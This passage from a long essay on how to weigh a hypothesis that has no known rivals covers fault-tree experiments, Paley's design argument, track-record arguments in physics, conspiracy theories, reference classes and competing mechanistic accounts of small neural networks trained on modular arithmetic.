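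He also accepts that if an asteroid destroyed the forest, it would become easier to be justified in believing that Bigfoot had never lived there, because no further exploration could turn up a better explanation. But the asteroid strike is no evidence about what lived in the forest, so the probability of the catch-all shouldn't fall just because nobody can look any more.

### How people judge what is missing

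Psychologists have tested how much probability people leave for possibilities that aren't in front of them. In *Fault Trees* (2012), a chapter first published as an article in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used tree diagrams that sort the reasons a car won't start into branches. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

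Other participants saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches. They should have added the missing cases to "all other problems". Judging by the estimates of students who saw the full tree, that branch should have grown from about 8 cases to about 47. Students who saw one of the shorter trees gave it 14. Experienced mechanics did better, but still moved only about half as many cases as they should have.

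These figures show that people can assign a catch-all category less than a third of what they would assign its contents if they saw them listed. The figures compare one group's estimates with another's, so they don't measure how often batteries really fail. The missing branches were ordinary things like the ignition, so it must be harder to leave enough room for an explanation that nobody has ever heard of.

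*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) again found that when branches were removed from the tree, not all of their probability went to "all other". It tested three possible reasons: people may not think of the missing causes, they may file them under one of the remaining branches, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The researchers varied the story that came with the tree, and had people generate causes and sort causes in separate tasks. They concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that unclear branches can add to the problem. Part of the original shortfall may therefore have come from people putting causes under other branches rather than forgetting them.

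The same bias appears outside fault trees. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) argues that the probability people assign to an event depends on how it is described. People find a hypothesis more probable when it is spelled out in detail, and less probable when its alternatives are. A sole explanation is usually described at length, while its alternative is just "something else", so people will probably give the explanation too much weight.

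Working on an explanation adds to the problem. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He thinks the task makes them treat it as true for a while, so that they see the question in its terms, interpret the evidence in its light, look for information that bears on it, and give less attention to the alternatives.

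In one of the earlier experiments, reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine one of the candidates winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. If briefly imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, a scientist who has spent five years developing a theory is badly placed to judge what the theory leaves out.

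Tešić and Hahn describe the effect of explanations on confidence as a consistent finding, and Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly in future events that they can easily imagine. But explanations don't always weaken the alternatives. When students and online workers read about four psychological studies, learning the results didn't reliably make other results harder for them to explain, with or without an explanation. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, found that explaining changed which hypotheses learners came up with but not how they judged them. Their study was about learning, so it doesn't refute Koehler, but it is a reason not to assume that explaining distorts every stage of reasoning.

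### When a whole group has no good explanation

In June 2025 the blogger tsvibt suggested, in *A regime-change power-vacuum conjecture about group belief*, how a group can become confident in a poor hypothesis. When a government falls, as in Iran in 1979, the faction best prepared to seize power tends to take over, whether or not it is sane or popular. Something similar may happen when a surprise discredits what everyone expected. People pick the best of the explanations they already had, when they ought to construct new ones that would have predicted the surprise. Even the best of the old explanations is poor, but the group becomes confident in it because people defer to each other and want to share a picture of the world.

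The blogger's example is large language models. Many people either denied that the models did anything impressive or concluded that artificial general intelligence had arrived or soon would. Tsvibt thought both explanations were poor and that people had overlooked a third, that the models' behaviour requires less general intelligence than anyone had supposed. The example is weaker now because it relied partly on the remark that the models hadn't yet done anything "interesting and superhuman and general", which is no longer true. The second explanation therefore looks a good deal better than it did.

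The conjecture has no data behind it, but the fault-tree experiments make it plausible. When some hypotheses are discredited, a group that forgets the catch-all will give too much of their lost probability to its leading hypothesis. If people also adopt each other's confidence, a newcomer may mistake a thousand believers for a thousand independent judgements.

### Paley's watch

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley argued that anyone who found a watch on a heath would conclude that it had a maker, because its parts work together for a purpose. He drew the same conclusion about living things, because the parts of an eye also work together for a purpose. People often describe design as the only serious explanation available before Darwin. Darwin recalled in his autobiography that Paley's argument had once seemed to him "so conclusive", but that it failed now that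 natural selection had been discovered.

Paley, however, knew of rivals and tried to eliminate them. One was chance. Another was that organs had developed over many generations through the efforts of the animals themselves, an idea close to one that Darwin's grandfather Erasmus had published in the 1790s. The most interesting was that nature had once produced every possible form of life, and that we see only those that could survive and reproduce. Paley objected that nobody sees nature producing new forms today, and that if every possible form had once existed, we should expect to find unicorns, mermaids and centaurs.

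David Hume suggested in 1779 that matter moving at random might eventually fall into stable arrangements that look designed. Sober and Oppy disagree about whether this was a serious alternative to design. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck published a full theory of evolution in 1809, but a reader could accept that species change and still find his mechanism unconvincing.

Whoever is right about that, nobody in 1802 had worked out a theory in which small inherited differences accumulate because some of them help organisms survive and reproduce. That theory was in the catch-all, very close to a rival that Paley had considered. His objections to the rival were reasonable. The absence of unicorns is a problem for the claim that every possible form once existed, but Darwin made no such claim. Refuting one version of an idea may not refute better versions, and their probability belongs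 in the catch-all.

Suppose a reader of Paley gave design a probability of 0.6, chance 0.2 and the catch-all 0.2, and then agreed that chance could practically never produce an eye. If an unknown explanation would make eyes as likely as design would, the probability of design rises to 0.75. If it would make them a tenth as likely, the probability rises to 0.97. The reader can't determine which of these is right from the comparison with chance, to which Paley devoted so much effort.

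### Setting the number

It is better to estimate the probability of the catch-all first, by asking how often the first explanation offered for this sort of problem is wrong. Someone who starts by deciding how strongly to believe the hypothesis will give the catch-all only what is left over, and the experiments suggest that this will be too little.

Suppose fish are dying in a lake, and the only explanation anybody has proposed is a pollutant from a factory. A biologist's first guess for "something else" is 0.10. She then divides it into kinds of explanation and gives each a probability:

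- There is nothing to explain, because the count is wrong or the deaths are normal for the season: 0.05.
- The cause is of a familiar kind, but nobody has suggested it for this lake: 0.20.
- Several minor causes are acting together: 0.05.
- The cause is of a kind that biologists don't yet know about: 0.05.

These add up to 0.35. That may be too high, since people tend to assign more total probability to the parts of a possibility than to the whole. She can treat 0.10 and 0.35 as the ends of a reasonable range.

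Next she learns that most of the dead fish were near the factory's outflow pipe. She gives this a probability of 0.6 if the pollutant is to blame. She has no model of how likely it would be under the catch-all, so she tries several values. The probability might be 0.1 if other causes would mostly kill fish all over the lake, or 0.5 if many of them would also kill more fish near the pipe, where the water is warmer. The table shows the probability that the pollutant is to blame.

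| Catch-all at the start | P(deaths near the pipe if the catch-all is true) = 0.1 | = 0.2 | = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The pollutant is the probable cause in every cell, but a regulator might close the factory at a probability of 0.98 and order more tests at 0.69. A regulator who can't defend one cell over another should report the whole range.

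The biologist can now add what she knows about the search for rivals. A search as strong as the one by ten independent groups doubles the odds, which would raise her probability from 0.85 to 0.92. She should make this adjustment only if she chose her catch-all without considering that search. Otherwise, she will count the search twice.

She can also look for a test like Perrin's. If she filters every living thing out of lake water and healthy fish still die in it, no infection killed them, not even one nobody has described. The catch-all then shrinks by the share she had given to infections.

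If a colleague then suggests a toxin from algae, its probability should be taken first from the familiar causes in the catch-all. If a strong search for rivals produced the suggestion, the pollutant's probability must fall too.

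## Correcting for the track record of similar hypotheses

The biologist at the lake could set the probability of her catch-all hypothesis more sensibly if she knew how often the first explanation of a fish kill turns out to be right. A track record is how often earlier hypotheses of the same type, or the experts who proposed them, were right. A poor record can cancel the entire boost that an explanation gets from having no rivals.

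### Three ways to lose the boost

The failure to find a rival, with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, raised the probability of the hypothesis discussed earlier from 0.2 to 0.47. How much a poor track record for similar hypotheses lowers it again depends on what was counted in compiling that record.

If a historian has counted every earlier hypothesis of this type, with or without rivals, and found that 5 per cent were right, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 4. The search was as good as before, so we still multiply the odds by 3.5, which gives 3.5 to 19, a probability of 16 per cent.

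Or she may have looked only at hypotheses that proved false, and counted how often the experts of the time had missed the true explanation. This count affects the ratio but not the prior. Suppose that experts propose wrong rivals equally often whether or not the hypothesis is true, and independently of whether anyone finds the true explanation. The ratio is then 1 divided by the probability that experts miss the true explanation when the hypothesis is false. The ratio is 3.5 only if they miss it less than three times in ten. If they have missed it nine times in ten, the ratio is only 1.1, and the probability of the hypothesis rises from 20 to 22 per cent.

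A track record can also include the boost already. Suppose the historian looked at 20 earlier hypotheses for which, as with ours, people had searched for rivals and found none, and 4 held up. Then 20 per cent is already the probability of such a hypothesis given that it has no known rivals. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 would raise it to 47 per cent, but only by counting the lack of known rivals twice. If each of the 20 searches did multiply the odds by 3.5, the hypotheses must have started at about 7 per cent, and the boost raised them to 20.

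She may still raise the figure if the present search was better than the old ones. If the old searches had a ratio of 2 and this one has a ratio of 3.5, the odds are multiplied by 3.5/2 and the probability rises to 30 per cent. But 20 cases is a small sample. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 4 successes in 20 are compatible with any long-run rate from about 6 to 44 per cent.

### Dawid's meta-inductive argument

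An explanation with no rivals deserves more weight if similar hypotheses have a good track record. In his 2017 paper, Dawid calls this the meta-inductive argument. Theories in a field that met certain conditions have tended to succeed, so a new theory that meets them is more likely to succeed too. A theory succeeds in this sense if it is empirically adequate within some range, such as up to a certain energy.

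Dawid thinks that neither the track record argument nor the no alternatives argument can be shown to be significant alone, but that together they can be. Past successes help to answer the worry that scientists found no rivals only because they weren't clever enough. If scientists had kept overlooking rivals, their own theories would usually have failed.

The meta-inductive argument has a different weakness in that a new theory's chance of success may differ from that of earlier theories. The lack of rivals helps here because it is a reason to group the new theory with earlier ones that also had no rivals.

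*Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2017) explains that, in Bayesian terms, what we learn from earlier cases about the number of alternatives becomes our prior for the number of alternatives to the new theory. In the earlier example, the probability of few rivals was 0.3, and the probability of H was 0.8 if there were few and 0.1 if there were many. Now suppose that another theory in the field has already passed its tests, and that H has few rivals if and only if that theory did. Its success was eight times as likely with few rivals as with many, so the probability of few rivals rises from 0.3 to 0.77, and the probability of H from 0.31 to 0.64, before anybody has looked for a rival to H. If scientists then look and find none, the probability of H rises to 0.74 on the easier version of the problem and 0.65 on the harder one.

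So a single past success can add more support than a whole search, but only because of that "if and only if". If there is an even chance that the two theories are alike in this way, the success raises the probability of H to 0.48 instead of 0.64. Dawid acknowledges that it is particularly tricky to decide whether string theory belongs with the standard model, since string theory is much harder and physicists understand it much less well. He therefore also relies on the problems that string theory unexpectedly solved.

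His combination applies the same reasoning as the historian's 20 cases, but with a favourable record. If most earlier theories without rivals succeeded, their success rate is the estimate for a new theory without rivals. That estimate already takes the lack of rivals into account, so it needs no further adjustment. But calculating the rate requires counting failures as well as successes, and the 2017 paper gives only examples of successes, chiefly the Higgs mechanism and the standard model.

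*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (Wolf 2023) recounts another worry about double counting, raised by the philosopher Cristin Chall. She argued that any successor to the standard model has to reproduce the model's successes, so those successes can't also support string theory through a track record. Dawid replied that the success of a whole research programme is a separate fact, which neither theory predicts. He is right that the two facts are separate. The collision data count once, as data that both theories have to fit, while the fact that physicists who reasoned in a certain way turned out to be right is evidence about that way of reasoning.

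### Cosmic inflation

Inflation is the hypothesis that the very early universe briefly expanded at an exponential rate. Alexei Starobinsky and Alan Guth proposed it around 1980. It would explain why the oldest light in the universe has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, although the regions it comes from seem too far apart ever to have influenced one another. It would also explain why space is so nearly flat. The hypothesis also traces galaxies back to tiny quantum fluctuations, although nobody had designed it to explain their origin.

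Andrei Linde, another of inflation's founders, counted its lack of rivals in its favour. He wrote in 2008 that after 25 years of attempts by many physicists, nobody knew any other way to construct a consistent cosmological theory. Wolf reports that Dawid and a co-author have since sketched a track record to support this argument. They cite particle physicists' great success with the kind of field that inflation needs, and note that cosmologists were right to trust general relativity at distances far beyond those at which it had been tested.

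Wolf thinks inflation doesn't belong with these successes. Without the Higgs mechanism, the standard model wrongly describes particles such as electrons as having no mass, so physicists had to add something like it or give up a theory that worked. Gravitational waves follow from the equations of general relativity, so anyone who trusted the theory had to expect them, and physicists announced the first direct detection in 2016. Inflation doesn't follow from an accepted theory, and no accepted theory needs it to fit the data. The big bang model agrees with what astronomers see if the universe started in the right state. Physicists find that state suspiciously special, but Wolf argues that nobody has a well-defined probability on which it is unlikely. He concludes that the case for inflation rests on how well it explains things, which he considers a better reason to pursue it than to believe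 it.

Wolf has found a real difference, but a track record adds little under his standard, because we hardly need to know how similar hypotheses have fared if the data and an accepted theory already require the hypothesis. A more useful record for inflation would cover earlier additions that physicists made to a working theory because something puzzled them, even though nothing contradicted the theory, and it would include the additions that failed.

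*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) makes a similar criticism of naturalness, roughly the expectation that a good theory won't depend on finely adjusted numbers. The paper argues that naturalness has a real track record, but that the record supports only the part of the idea that was already well grounded.

The claim that inflation has no rivals is doubtful too. Wolf calls it premature, because some cosmologists are working on models in which the universe contracted before it expanded. These models can also make space flat and uniform, though they often need extra complications. *Sharper Eyes to see Universe's First Instant* (Afshordi 2026) lists several current accounts of the beginning, including Starobinsky's version of inflation, holographic cosmologies and a "bi-thermal" Big Bang that Afshordi proposed with João Magueijo. When he and his colleagues fixed certain properties of neutrinos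 at their standard values, the data disfavoured both Starobinsky's version and the bi-thermal model at roughly 95 per cent confidence. He warns that this result depends on the assumptions.

Primordial gravitational waves, ripples in space left over from the universe's first instant, could strengthen the case for inflation. Wolf thinks that waves with the right properties might rule out the known alternatives and make something like inflation necessary, much as the Higgs mechanism was. Cosmologists measure the strength of the waves by a number called *r*. In 2014 the BICEP2 team at the South Pole announced that it had found the waves, with *r* at about 0.20. A joint analysis with the Planck team then replaced that claim with an upper limit of 0.12, according to *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)* (2026). *First constraints on causal sources of primordial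 gravitational waves* (2026) reports no significant detection and puts *r* below 0.033.

This counts against the versions of inflation that predict stronger waves, but there are many others. Wolf cites a survey that found 74 versions of the simplest kind alone. The Simons Foundation announced in October that another observatory had fully joined the search (*Now Fully Online, Simons Observatory Begins Probe of Universe’s Birth*, 2026).

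### Stanford's missed theories

Kyle Stanford has compiled the best-known record of scientists failing to think of alternatives to their theories, using nineteenth-century theories of heredity as evidence. An older argument, the pessimistic induction, is that today's successful theories are probably false because many earlier successful theories turned out to be false. Someone defending today's theories can answer that they are better than the earlier ones. Kopf (2025), in *The problem of unconceived alternatives in science and religion*, explains why this answer doesn't work against Stanford. His record is about theorists, so a defender would have to show that today's scientists are better than their predecessors at thinking of alternatives.

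Kopf sets out the argument in steps:

1. Eliminating rivals is a reliable way to find the truth only if scientists can be reasonably sure that they have considered nearly all the serious ones.
2. In fundamental science, they have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of the time supported well and that later scientists accepted.
3. So they are probably failing to think of such alternatives now.
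4. So elimination is not a reliable way to establish fundamental theories.

Scientists can meet the standard in step 1 without having thought of every serious theory. If they have thought of 99 out of 100, the true one is very probably among them. Far-fetched possibilities don't count, so Lipton's monkey on snowshoes doesn't support Stanford's argument.

Stanford illustrates this with Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and produce similar parts in the offspring. On this theory, the parent's body shapes what the child inherits. Darwin was exceptionally good at thinking of explanations, but on Stanford's reading he never thought of the alternative that parent and child resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

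Science is now much larger and better organized, but Stanford doesn't think this removes the problem. Kopf reports that Stanford grants that modern scientific communities are better at testing and applying theories, but considers them no less likely than earlier ones to miss alternatives.

Ruhmkorff (2015) uses Bayesian reasoning in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* to argue that if there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as our best one, the catch-all must be at least about as probable as our best theory. Suppose both have a probability of 0.3 and the listed rivals share the other 0.4. Ruling out every listed rival raises the best theory to 0.3/0.6, or one half. Ruhmkorff thinks it can't go higher, because it is hard to see how anyone could get evidence against a theory that nobody has stated. A sole explanation is limited to one half or less from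 the start, since the catch-all is its only alternative. Perrin's work on Brownian motion suggests that this limit is a little too strict, because his test counted against outside causes that nobody had named.

But Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford's cases show at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when these exist, not that such alternatives probably exist for any particular theory today. On his view, the cases push the ratio in the calculation towards 1 but leave the prior unchanged. If experts miss the true theory nine times in ten, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.2 stays near 0.2, and one that experiments have already raised to 0.9 stays near 0.9.

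This is a good reply to the historical record Stanford offers, but not to every record he might have offered. His cases also involve false theories that had no known rivals. If most theories without known rivals had turned out to be false, that low success rate would apply directly to a new theory without rivals. But Stanford selected episodes in which scientists had missed something, so he can't get this rate without also counting the sole explanations that lasted.

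Ruhmkorff thinks that we may one day have evidence that few alternatives remain, if theories stay stable for a very long time while people try hard to replace them. Today's scientists would not live to see that evidence. Until it arrives, he tentatively allows them to be optimistic or pessimistic about the catch-all, partly because some would work less well on a theory they thought was probably false. That may be a reason for a scientist to stay hopeful, but it doesn't give outside readers a reason to raise their estimate of the theory's probability.

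Dawid and Stanford find such different records in the same history because they score it differently. Newton's theory of gravity is a success by Dawid's standard, since its predictions are accurate wherever gravity is weak and speeds are low. It is a failure if the test is whether gravity is really a force that acts across empty space. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) makes the general point that an optimistic induction can count the empirical content that later theories kept, while a pessimistic one counts the entities and properties they dropped, and both can be correct. So a record like "4 of 20 held up" tells us little unless we know what counted as holding up.

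### Conspiracy theories and judging by type

Some people object to using a track record because it seems unfair to hold other hypotheses' failures against this one. Philosophers have debated this objection in the case of conspiracy theories. Particularists say that we must judge each theory on its own evidence, and the particularist Charles Pigden calls it a superstition to think that conspiracy theories as such are suspect. Generalists answer that we may judge them as a class. If we use the term for theories that allege a secret plot and contradict what the relevant experts agree on, the vast majority have been false. For example, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, people linked it to Hillary Clinton. Many of these theories also contradict one another, so most would have to be false even if nobody had checked any of them.

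The generalists are right to start with a low prior. They can still consider the evidence, and strong evidence can overcome the prior. People once dismissed mass collection of Americans' data by the US National Security Agency as a conspiracy theory, but Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that it was happening. But if one conspiracy theory in a thousand is true, the next one needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a thousand to become as likely as not.

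Fitting the facts is, alone, weaker evidence than that. Believers can make a conspiracy theory fit almost anything, for instance by deciding that the people who deny the plot are part of it. If false conspiracy theories fit the facts nearly as often as true ones, the fit has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A lack of rivals often provides just as little support for an explanation. At the end of his presidency, Donald Trump gave a farewell address from a stage with 17 flags, and some followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory took the number as a signal because Q is the seventeenth letter. This may well have been the only explanation anyone offered for the 17 flags, since hardly anyone else thought the number needed explaining.

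The particularists have a better point about definitions. They usually count any theory that alleges a conspiracy as a conspiracy theory, including the accepted account of the September 11 attacks, and theories in that class have been right much more often. They can also object that the silliest conspiracy theories lower the prior for the rest. Generalists reply that the low prior applies before we look at the details. But somebody judging a particular theory has usually seen some of the details, and if these put it in a narrower class with its own track record, she has a reason to use that record instead.

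### One case, two reference classes

The reference class is the set of earlier cases from which we calculate a track record. Every hypothesis belongs to many reference classes, and their success rates can differ widely.

Suppose the biologist finds records of 50 earlier fish kills in her region. The first explanation proposed was right in 10 of them. In 10 of the 50 cases, the first explanation was a pollutant from a nearby factory, and it was right in 6 of those. The records include explanations with and without rivals, so she can still double the odds if a search as strong as the one by ten independent groups found no rival.

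| Reference class | Right | Prior | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first explanations of fish kills | 10 of 50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Those that blamed a nearby factory | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A compromise between the two | | 0.40 | 0.57 |

She would conclude that the pollutant is probably not the cause if she used the broad class, but that it probably is if she used the narrow one. Both counts are correct. The cases in the narrow class are more like hers, but there are only ten of them, and they are compatible with any long-run rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. The broad class gives a tighter range, from about 10 to 34 per cent.

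The compromise in the last row adds ten imaginary cases to the narrow class, with the same success rate as the broad class, which makes 8 right out of 20. The number ten reflects a judgement about how relevant the broad class is to factory cases. Someone who thinks factory cases are quite different would add fewer.

She also has to avoid using the same evidence twice. If she had counted only cases in which the dead fish lay near the factory's pipe, she couldn't then treat the fish's position as further evidence against the factory.

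Ruhmkorff runs into the same problem with Stanford's history. If nineteenth-century biologists missed the right theory of heredity, it isn't obvious whether we should doubt modern genetics more than modern chemistry. Genetics is about the same subject as the old theories, but it is very different from them.

Ruhmkorff sees more promise in the method of John Ioannidis, who studied why later research so often contradicts medical studies from top journals. Ioannidis looked for features that make errors more likely, such as small samples, trials that aren't randomized, and journals that prefer positive results. A class based on such features gives better grounds for predicting the next case, because the features help explain the failures. He says Stanford hasn't identified anything similar for fundamental theories, except that the scientists are human.

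Without a rule like this, people can choose whichever class suits them. Supporters of string theory can group it with the standard model, while critics can group it with earlier failed attempts at unification. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* calls this "reference class tennis". It helps to choose the class before looking up its success rate, and to report the result for every class a reasonable critic might prefer.

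### Experts who chose their field

The post itself is about a problem with asking experts, who know the most about a hypothesis but are also the people who found it promising enough to study. Most people who become string theorists already think string theory has some merit. Among philosophers of religion, 70 per cent accept theism or lean towards it, compared with 16 per cent of all respondents to a large survey of philosophers. If this gap came only from people's choice of field, theists must have been about 12 times as likely as other philosophers to go into the philosophy of religion. We can't tell from the two percentages how much of the gap arose that way, since some philosophers of religion may have changed their minds after studying the arguments.

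Such a gap can arise without bias. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argues that even if everyone reasoned perfectly from the same starting point, people would come across different evidence, and those who happened to see favourable evidence would be more likely to enter the field. A commenter objected that perfectly rational people who knew one another's opinions would come to agree. The author answered that agreement would require them to share all their beliefs faster than new evidence changed them.

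Incentives make matters worse. Nobody can observe expertise directly, so people judge it by signs such as citations and a confident manner, which gives researchers a reason to improve the signs as well as their work. We therefore often overestimate expertise most in the people who look most expert.

A report that a theory has no rivals is weaker evidence because of selection: a physicist who finds a rival promising may leave to work on it, and then no longer be counted as an expert on the original theory. Selection can also distort the track record. Suppose again that 4 of 20 earlier sole explanations held up. The experts in the field remember all 4 successes, which are in their textbooks, but only 6 of the 16 failures, because the people who worked on the other 10 have left. They will honestly report that 4 out of 10 held up. If they then forget that all of these hypotheses lacked rivals,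 and multiply the odds by 3.5 for the lack of rivals, they will give the next one a probability of 70 per cent instead of the correct 20 per cent.

Critics can make the opposite mistake if they collect only failures. A fairer record would start with all the hypotheses scientists were proposing at some date, for instance in one year's journals, and follow each one until it succeeded, failed or disappeared.

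## A single proposed mechanism inside a neural network

In the small neural networks that researchers have examined most closely, explanations that had no rival have repeatedly gained one within a year. One would expect such explanations to be safer than most, because researchers can inspect a network, change any number inside it and rerun it as often as they like, whereas a historian can only count how often earlier scientists were wrong.

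A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. This output is called its activation. The last layer scores every possible answer, and the network outputs the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers, but nobody decides how it should reach them.

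A mechanism claim is a statement that a model produces a behaviour by a particular internal computation. Two pupils may both say that 17 times 6 is 102, although one added 60 and 42 and the other took 18 from 120. Their answers don't show which method each pupil used, so a teacher has to look at their working. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover a network's working from its weights and activations.

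### How researchers support a mechanism claim

Suppose a researcher claims that a network uses a certain group of neurons to do a task. She can test this by ablation: delete those neurons and check that the network fails, then restore them, delete all the others, and check that it still works. She can also change activations partway through a computation, for instance by flipping a sign or copying in a value from a different input, and check that the answer changes as her account predicts. Or she can replace the neurons with the formula they supposedly compute and see whether the network behaves as before.

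These experiments are much better evidence than a suggestive pattern in the weights. But passing them supports a mechanism only to the extent that other mechanisms would have failed them, and that is hard to judge when nobody has described any others.

Researchers usually haven't looked for a rival explanation, because working out even one mechanism takes so much labour. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, say that their analysis of a single-layer network needed significant manual effort. Once a team has an explanation that passes its tests, it has little reason to look for another, and the next team tends to build on the one it found. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), for example, studied networks trained on harder sums and assumed the kind of mechanism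 that Nanda's team had found, because its networks had a similar design. This was a sensible way to save time, but it means the paper doesn't count as a search for rival mechanisms.

### Adding on a clock face

Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to do modular addition. This is how we add hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. The networks were trained on a clock with 113 hours. Transformers have an attention step that combines information from different parts of the input in proportions that depend on the input.

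The main network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized them but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get those right too, so it must have acquired some general method.

According to the team, the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, the same direction as 30 degrees, where the 1 is. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, which is highest when the two coincide.

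The network did this on five circles at once. Consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart on one circle and 35/113 apart on another. On any single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right answer, which scores 1. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle, so it has the highest total when the network adds the scores.

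The evidence was thorough. The cosine formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. A simple formula in the sines and cosines of one circle fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing the neurons with those formulas raised the loss, a measure of error, by only 3 per cent. Performance fell to chance when the team removed the five circles' frequencies, and the loss fell by 70 per cent when it removed everything else from the scores.

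The rival appeared five months later. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add on a clock with 59 hours. The first, a standard transformer, added angles, a method they named Clock. In the second, they fixed the attention step so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight. This network also learned to add perfectly, but it used the point halfway between the two numbers.

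On a clock face, the point halfway between 12 and 1 is near the rim, in the direction of half past twelve. The point halfway between 10 and 3 is in the same direction but much nearer the centre, and the point halfway between 6 and 7 is on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 1 in clock arithmetic, and the midpoint of every such pair is on the same straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this method Pizza, because the lines divide the disc into slices.

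Pizza, unlike Clock, has trouble adding numbers that are opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 6 on a clock and the second to 8. The right answer should therefore get a low score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, and it did in the network with fixed attention. That network got 91 per cent of sums right when only its three main circles were left, while the standard one still got them all.

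When Zhong and colleagues examined one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores of the network with fixed attention. The Clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained 75 per cent. If nobody had thought of Pizza, a researcher could easily have attributed the remaining 25 per cent to noise and reported good support for Clock.

The discovery of Pizza refuted the general idea that networks trained on this task will rediscover the same familiar method. It didn't overturn the original claim about the original network, since Zhong and colleagues agree that standard one-layer transformers can use Clock. Across one-layer networks with varying amounts of attention, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in the clean circles that both methods need. In networks with two to four layers, between 6 and 12 per cent did. Most of the networks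 therefore still belonged to the catch-all of methods not yet identified. Some of these arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left it to later research to find out how those networks add.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports the trigonometry, in a model that produces an image of the answer. But Clock and Pizza both produce waves that depend on the sum of the two numbers, so finding such waves isn't enough to tell which method the model uses.

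### Shuffling cards

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Clock account to a much larger family of tasks. Its main example amounts to shuffling five cards. The cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as one of the 120. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single one that has the same effect.

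Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network has memorized such matrices and multiplies them in its middle layer, and that it then scores each candidate by the effect of doing the two shuffles and then undoing the candidate. For the set of matrices that mattered most in their main network, the score is the number of cards that end up back where they started, minus one. Only the right candidate returns all five cards to their starting places and scores 4.

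They offered the same kinds of evidence as before. Two sets of grids explained 85 per cent of the variance in the scores. Replacing the neurons with the exact grid entries lowered the loss by 70 per cent, and removing the main set of multiplied grids from the neurons made the network perform worse than random guessing. The team found the same signs in seven families of tasks and two network designs.

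In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup exactly but found no sign that the network multiplied grids, except in the trivial case where each grid is a single number, 1 or −1. On their account, each neuron checks something much simpler, such as whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5.

A neuron can do this by adding two numbers. The first depends on where the first shuffle sends the card in position 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for positions 1 to 5. The second depends on which position's card the second shuffle sends to position 5, and uses the same values with the signs reversed. If the first shuffle sends the card to position 2 and the second sends the card in position 2 to position 5, the neuron adds 2 and −2 and gets zero, which means the first card has reached position 5. If the second shuffle instead sends the card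 in position 4 to position 5, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, which rules out every candidate that puts the first card in position 5. There are 25 such pairs of starting and ending positions, and together they are enough to identify any shuffle.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they predict nearly the same scores. A network that checks the cards one by one and adds up the results will give higher scores to candidates that put more cards in the right place. The grid account also predicts the number of correctly placed cards, apart from the constant. Stander and colleagues proved a general version of this point. They concluded that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts, and they couldn't reproduce the rest.

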